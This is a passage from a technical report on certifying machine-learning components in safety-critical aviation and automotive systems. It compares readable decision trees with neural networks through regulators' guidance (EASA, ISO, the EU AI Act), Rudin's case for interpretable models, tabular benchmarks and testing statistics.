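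Suppose an engineer allows only trees with four checks, each comparing one of two inputs with one of 100 thresholds. There are 14 ways to arrange four checks in a tree, 200⁴ ways to choose them and 2⁵ ways to label the leaves, so N is about 7 × 10¹¹. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit is 3.9 percentage points. A network with 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so the formula gives a limit of 380 percentage points, which is useless. More refined formulas for networks are often still too loose to help.

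The small tree does better because there are few such trees, and this holds whether or not anyone reads the tree that training produces. But 3.9 points is too wide to rule out the brake tree's fault, which affects 1.3% of the input space. Separate test data are more informative and work equally well for both models. If 10,000 independent new cases all pass, the failure rate under the same conditions is at most about 0.03%, again with 95% confidence.

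Trees may be less stable than networks, which is the weakness that Delseny and colleagues list. An applicant with a small tree would have to show that a few new recordings hardly affect its decisions, even if they change the tree's structure.

EASA considers formal methods promising, but finds that they currently appear limited to local evaluations, which cover only inputs close to a known case. That is still a fair description for large image networks, but the ACAS Xu proofs show that it is too pessimistic for small networks with measured inputs.

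#### What EASA means by explainability

EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system. It defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at the right time, about how the system produces its results. A component can meet this definition even if nobody could read it from beginning to end.

The definition covers two groups with different needs. Developers, certification authorities and accident investigators need detailed information about the model's inner workings, for example to find regions of the input space where it performs badly. Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations they can use while they work. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a system for the second group, on show at EASA's conference in September 2026, that helps a crew compare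 options. Its maker says the crew should be able to trace the software's reasoning while the pilot decides.

Explanations for developers partly replace structural coverage, because EASA expects them to strengthen the evidence that the model has no unintended function. An untested branch may reveal such a function in ordinary code, but in a learned model an engineer would look for signs that the output depends on something irrelevant, such as a mark on the runway that happened to appear in most training images.

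EASA also expects that applicants will not always be able to examine a model's inner workings in enough detail to meet every objective, in which case they have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. The paper therefore doesn't require an interpretable model, though it considers a model that can't be interpreted less well supported.

The paper reports that learned models still dominate industry proposals, but that aviation's high safety standards have pushed some applicants back towards AI built on explicit knowledge and logic. This preference supports the engineers' old view.

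### From guidance to rules in aviation

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August 2026. It adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. Symbolic AI includes rule-based systems, so the proposed issue covers handwritten rules and learned models in one framework.

The binding rules will come from a separate rulemaking task. EASA published a first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to Ryan. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a planned second proposal, which would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press account, describes the first proposal's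 requirements as independent of technology, so if they stay that way, a five-leaf decision tree and a deep network will face the same rules.

Rules of this kind leave much of the technical detail to industry standards. SAE and EUROCAE have been working on one, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. They want authorities to recognize it as a means of compliance, so that an applicant who follows it can show that a learned component meets the rules.

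Publication has slipped repeatedly. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. The draft then drew extensive comments from industry, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave a new target of the third quarter of 2026. In December 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

The standard covers aeronautical systems that use machine learning and has no separate version for decision trees or neural networks. The committee plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for 2027 and is also preparing one on human factors, the field in which EASA places explanations for pilots. Its subgroups work on the learning process, on implementation and verification, and on the safety of the whole system. This division resembles EASA's approach, which adds evidence about data and learning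 to the usual evidence about code.

The group's web page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. This description, like the similar remark by Delseny and colleagues, fits training better than it fits a finished decision tree. A finished tree is deterministic, so an assessor who took the description literally would worry about random behaviour when a misplaced threshold is the more likely problem.

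### Cars and other machines

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. Such a specification has a lower status than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a network overlooking a pedestrian in unusual clothing.

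ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI methods in general and does not reserve the highest risk levels for interpretable ones. Developers have to build a safety argument from requirements for the component and its data, tests, safety analyses, and observation of the system in use, with no single metric replacing branch coverage. Explainability can support that argument, but not every component has to be explainable.

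ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 on functional safety and AI, comes closest to Wachenfeld and Winner's distinction. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review it with the existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** the existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify further methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
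- **Class III:** no known set of methods is sufficient.

The report also distinguishes between ways a product can use the technology, from AI that takes part in a safety function to AI that can't affect one.

A small decision tree with a written requirement would probably fall into Class I. A small network such as ACAS Xu would probably fall into Class II, because proofs can provide evidence that reviews can't. The boundaries between classes move as the available methods improve. Progress on ACAS Xu since 2017 has strengthened the case for putting such a network in Class II, even though people still can't interpret it.

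TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives advice and imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC planned a successor, TS 22440, to turn this advice into requirements that an assessor can check.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need third-party assessment. The main requirements for high-risk systems, in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data quality, documentation, records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

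Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft and cars. Instead, lawmakers have to take these requirements into account when they write the rules for each industry. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking task, therefore lists a response to that section of the Act as its first objective. EASA also ties the first proposal to the areas of aviation that Article 108 of the Act identifies. The Act is still changing, and THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) describes new rules that apply from 2 December 2026.

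The Act distinguishes learned rules from handwritten ones, but it does not distinguish between trees, forests and networks. Its definition of an AI system excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. The brake tree's five rules are therefore ordinary software if an engineer writes them by hand, but probably an AI system if an algorithm learns them from recordings, even though both versions make the same decisions and a reviewer could read either in a minute.

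The transparency requirement is also weaker than the interpretability that white-box testing needs. It requires that people who use a high-risk system can interpret its output and use it appropriately. This adds little for an airbag, because nobody reads the system's output before the airbag fires. The Act requires testing against measures and thresholds that the developer has defined in advance, but not structural coverage. Such testing is possible for any type of model.

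### A trial with a landing system

Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reports on a trial of the new approach with a neural network. In a joint study, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean defined the framework for learning assurance, using the example of a system that guides an aircraft to the runway using camera images. EASA's concept paper later included this system among the cases to which the agency partially applied its guidelines.

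The study tried out a method of assurance and did not approve a product. It also shows why EASA could not simply have insisted on readable models. A runway is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian, so a small decision tree would have been no easier to check against its requirements and would probably have been much worse at finding the runway.

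## Should safety-relevant components be limited to readable models?

Neither the aviation and automotive standards nor the EU's AI Act limits safety-relevant components to readable models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should use readable models for all high-stakes decisions. Engineers who want to certify autonomous aircraft have argued that requiring such models would make flying less safe.

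### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should train models people can understand, rather than train black boxes and explain them afterwards. An explanation that always matched a black box could replace it, and any other explanation is sometimes wrong about the model.

On data whose inputs have a natural meaning, such as a person's age, deep networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. The usual objection to requiring readable models is that they are less accurate, which Rudin calls a myth for this kind of data.

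Her main example is the prediction of arrests. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a commercial risk score that draws on more than 130 facts about a person. An algorithm called CORELS learned three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years if the person is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three.

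The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS and need fewer facts about each person, so clerks have fewer chances to make a mistake. If a clerk has a 1% chance of entering each of COMPAS's 130 facts incorrectly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth including. CORELS can guarantee that no other rule list has a lower combined penalty for errors and length. Common tree-growing algorithms can't guarantee this, and Rudin notes that they might use 200 conditions where five would do.

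Readability can also make a model more accurate over time. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team correct errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, which improved the predictions significantly.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin adds that standard machine-learning models are no better at predicting arrests, but whether the police arrest someone depends on many factors that no record contains. An airbag uses physical measurements of a crash already happening, so a more complex model may help more there.

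### The case for certifying by performance

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) write, "We choose not to open the AI black box." Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, which was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. The three argue that network designs are too numerous and change too quickly for assessors to certify each from the inside. They also argue that allowing only interpretable models would limit performance and prevent the safety improvements that machine learning offers. In their view, understanding a network's inner layers may help its developers find bugs but is unnecessary for certification, which should depend on how the whole system performs.

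One example is a network that finds the runway in camera images. Conventional software checks its output, for instance by comparing the resulting position with those from other guidance systems. The network must not fail in more than one in 10,000 approaches. To estimate its failure rate, an algorithm simulates approaches and fits a simple statistical model of the conditions under which the network fails, choosing each new approach to be as informative as possible.

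After 33 simulated approaches, the estimate was 0.58%, or 58 times the limit. Durand and colleagues stopped early to show what a developer could do next. One option was to use the network only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit.

Drawing this map of a network's failures didn't require access to the weights. But the map has only two dimensions, the distance to the runway and the angle of descent, so it can't show a fault that depends on something else, such as a shadow across the tarmac. It also relies on the simulator. The real images that the developers had set aside for certification came from just nine flights.

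Confirming the limit with real flights would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo airline operated more than 400 flights a week, so it could have recorded that many in about a year and a half. For functions whose failure would be catastrophic, Durand and colleagues list a limit of one failure in a billion approaches, which the same fleet would need more than 140,000 years to confirm. Certifying by performance alone is therefore realistic only for moderately critical functions.

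### How accurate are readable models on tables of measurements?

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced *TabArena*, a benchmark that researchers keep up to date. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept the 51 that represented real prediction tasks on tables. Models receive Elo ratings, as in chess. A model with a 400-point lead over another should win ten out of eleven comparisons between them. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

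In 2025, the best neural networks matched boosted trees or slightly outperformed them. Foundation models have since taken the top places. These large networks are already trained on many other tables, mostly artificial ones, and take the new training examples as input together with the case to be predicted. The following ratings come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows how much lower the error would be, on average, with the best method for each dataset.

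| Model | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model, default settings) | 1,957 | 4% |
| RealMLP (neural network, tuned) | 1,406 | 16% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees, tuned) | 1,368 | 18% |
| Explainable boosting machine (tuned) | 1,220 | 21% |
| Random forest (tuned) | 1,138 | 23% |
| Linear model (tuned) | 949 | 35% |

The explainable boosting machine, which engineers can plot piece by piece, is expected to beat the random forest in 62% of comparisons. An engineer who chooses the unreadable forest may therefore be giving up readability without gaining accuracy, although the forest is slightly ahead on the 13 datasets where the output is a number. The explainable model is expected to win only 30% of comparisons against LightGBM and between 1% and 2% against the best foundation model. The benchmark averages eight copies of most models, so a single readable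 copy would probably score a little lower.

Foundation models are much harder to verify than other models on the list. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with 220 million parameters, more than any network in the 2026 verification competition. That model might make better predictions for an airbag with 30 inputs, but engineers would have no realistic hope of a proof for now.

TabArena draws its test cases from the same mix as the training data. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces a newer benchmark that also includes datasets whose test cases come from whole groups left out of training, such as all the patients of one hospital, or from a later period than the training data. Prior Labs reports that carefully tuned ordinary networks still do best on such datasets. A carmaker faces a similar problem when it puts an airbag component into a car model that is missing from its crash data, so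 it shouldn't rely on TabArena's ranking.

#### Single trees

The leaderboard doesn't include single decision trees, but *XNNTab* (2025) compares them with other models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally. The tree was within about 0.03 of the random forest on six datasets and ahead on two of those. On the seventh, it scored 0.448, compared with 0.596 for the forest and 0.632 for a neural network. An engineer can therefore learn little from an average over many datasets about how the models will compare on their own.

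A single tree can still be large. *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?* (2024) reports competitive accuracy for a carefully optimized tree, but its experiments include trees with a depth of 12, which can have up to 4,096 leaves.

Better training algorithms can make trees smaller. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared standard tree-growing algorithms with ones that find the optimal tree of a given size, using 109 real datasets. The optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on average. Without a size limit, standard trees could match or exceed that accuracy, but they were still larger. If a standard algorithm produces an inaccurate small tree, it is worth trying an algorithm that finds optimal trees before giving up on readability.

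Other readable models are also worth trying. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting numbers, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Such a search might find that braking depends on v − x. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, as an airbag does.

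### Choosing among equally good models

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, call them the Rashomon set, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. The set contains every model *f* that satisfies

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Here L is the error on the training data, f* is the best model of the chosen type, and θ is the extra error an engineer will accept. Suppose the best of 1,000 candidate models is wrong in 2% of cases, θ is one percentage point, and 50 candidates are wrong in at most 3% of cases. The Rashomon set then contains those 50 models, and the Rashomon ratio, the set's share of all candidates, is 5%.

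A large set of accurate models is likely to include a readable one. If one candidate in 20 is readable, and readable candidates are as likely as others to be accurate, a set of 50 accurate models has a 92% chance of including at least one readable model. For a set of two, the chance is 10%. The proofs by Semenova and colleagues instead assume that simple models can closely approximate the complex ones. They advise running several standard algorithms first. If all of them perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a search for a readable model is worth the effort.

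Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios, which they use to explain why simple models do so well in criminal justice, health care and lending. The finding is less encouraging for a brake or an airbag, where physics determines much of the right answer, so engineers can't assume that simple models will do as well there.

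Rashomon sets also give a reason to prefer readable models that doesn't depend on accuracy. The brake tree in the earlier examples does not brake at gaps above 30 metres, and raising that threshold to 40 metres fixes it. If the recordings contain no vehicle closing at more than 18 m/s at gaps between 30 and 40 metres, both versions make the same errors on the data. Their accuracy on this data is therefore identical, but a reader can choose the safe version by comparing the two thresholds with the requirement. With two equally accurate networks, a tester would have to prove a relevant property of them or happen to test an input that reveals the difference.

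### Why no small tree competes on images

According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), trees can't outperform networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features because trees check one input at a time.

The problem appears even in a very simple task, such as detecting whether any pixel is white in an otherwise black image of 30 by 32 pixels. A decision tree can't output "no" until it has checked all 960 pixels, so it needs 960 checks and 961 leaves. A single ReLU unit can do this by adding up the pixels, because its output is above zero if any of them is white.

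Pedestrians are far harder to detect because they can appear anywhere in the image, at any size and in any clothing. A decision tree of depth ten bases its output on at most ten pixels.

Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. She proposes building some interpretability into the network, for example by having it compare a new image with known cases. People could then see which cases the network had used, but they would still have to trust its measure of similarity. A rule that allowed only models as readable as a small decision tree would in practice ban learned components that work from camera images.

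### A known fault or an estimated failure rate

When the inputs are measurements, engineers may be able to choose between a less accurate model whose faults they know exactly and a more accurate one whose failure rate they can only estimate.

The brake tree fails to brake on 1.3% of its input space, and a tester can find exactly where by checking its leaves. Suppose the alternative is an unreadable network that has passed 3,000 random tests, which means its failure rate is at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If cars meet 100,000 situations a year, spread evenly over the input space, the tree fails about 1,300 times and the network at most about 100 times. On these assumptions, it would be hard to justify requiring the tree.

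But real situations aren't spread evenly. The tree fails only at closing speeds above 30 m/s. In a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h, even two cars meeting head-on close at less than 28 m/s, so the tree never fails if drivers obey the limit. On a motorway, a car approaching a stationary queue at 130 km/h (36 m/s) should brake once the gap falls below 36 metres, but the tree doesn't brake until 30 metres, which is too late every time. An engineer can work out both results without testing, whereas the network's 0.1% applies only to the mix of situations in its tests.

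The number of tests matters too. Let *m* be the share of situations in use in which the tree fails. The network has passed *n* tests, and the situations in which it fails may be up to *k* times as common in use as in those tests. The tests show that the network is safer if

3k/n < m, or n > 3k/m

| Tree's failure rate in use (*m*) | Tests needed if *k* = 1 | Tests needed if *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
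| 1.3% | about 230 | about 4,600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 6 million |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The neural network has the advantage if engineers can collect many independent tests under realistic conditions. The decision tree has the advantage if tests are scarce, as with crashes, or if nobody knows how conditions in use will differ from test conditions.

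The last row applies whenever engineers can remove the known fault, either by repairing the tree or by restricting the component to cities. Engineers cannot remove every known fault. If a readable model ignores a sensor because using it would make the model too complicated, engineers may know exactly which crashes it gets wrong but be unable to correct them while keeping the model readable.

The proofs about ACAS Xu show that finding all of a model's faults doesn't always require a readable model. Rudin compares readable models with black boxes that people try to explain, and doesn't consider unreadable models whose faults can be found by proof.

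Rudin suggests prohibiting black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Judging by TabArena, a strict version of this rule would seldom apply to tabular data, because some black box is nearly always at least slightly more accurate. Her weaker, more practical proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. An assessor could then see how much accuracy the black box adds and ask whether its developers have run enough tests to demonstrate that gain.

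### Constraining a complex model from the start

Engineers can also use a complex model to build a readable one. In the Validation by Design project, THI wants to introduce constraints while engineers are still designing the algorithm. For example, deep learning could identify relevant features that people can interpret, and engineers could then use those features to build a classifier that can be validated.

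For the automatic brake, engineers might learn from a network that the ratio x/v matters most, and a tree could then decide when to brake with a single check of that ratio. If ordinary code calculates the ratio from radar readings, the finished component contains no network. But if a network has to extract the gap from camera images while the car is driving, engineers can read the tree but still have to test that network as a black box.

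Another option is to limit the depth of the trees in an ensemble. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) recommends a depth of two. Each leaf then depends on at most two inputs, so software can rewrite the ensemble as a sum of curves for single inputs and surfaces for pairs, which engineers can plot. The paper reports that such ensembles can be more accurate than explainable boosting machines. With 30 inputs, though, engineers could have up to 435 surfaces to review.

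*XNNTab* takes a similar approach with neural networks, using an extra component to split the network's internal signals into features people can interpret. On the dataset where the single tree scored 0.448, this model scored 0.634, about the same as an ordinary network. The score measures the model's predictions, so testers would have to check separately whether people's descriptions of the features are correct.
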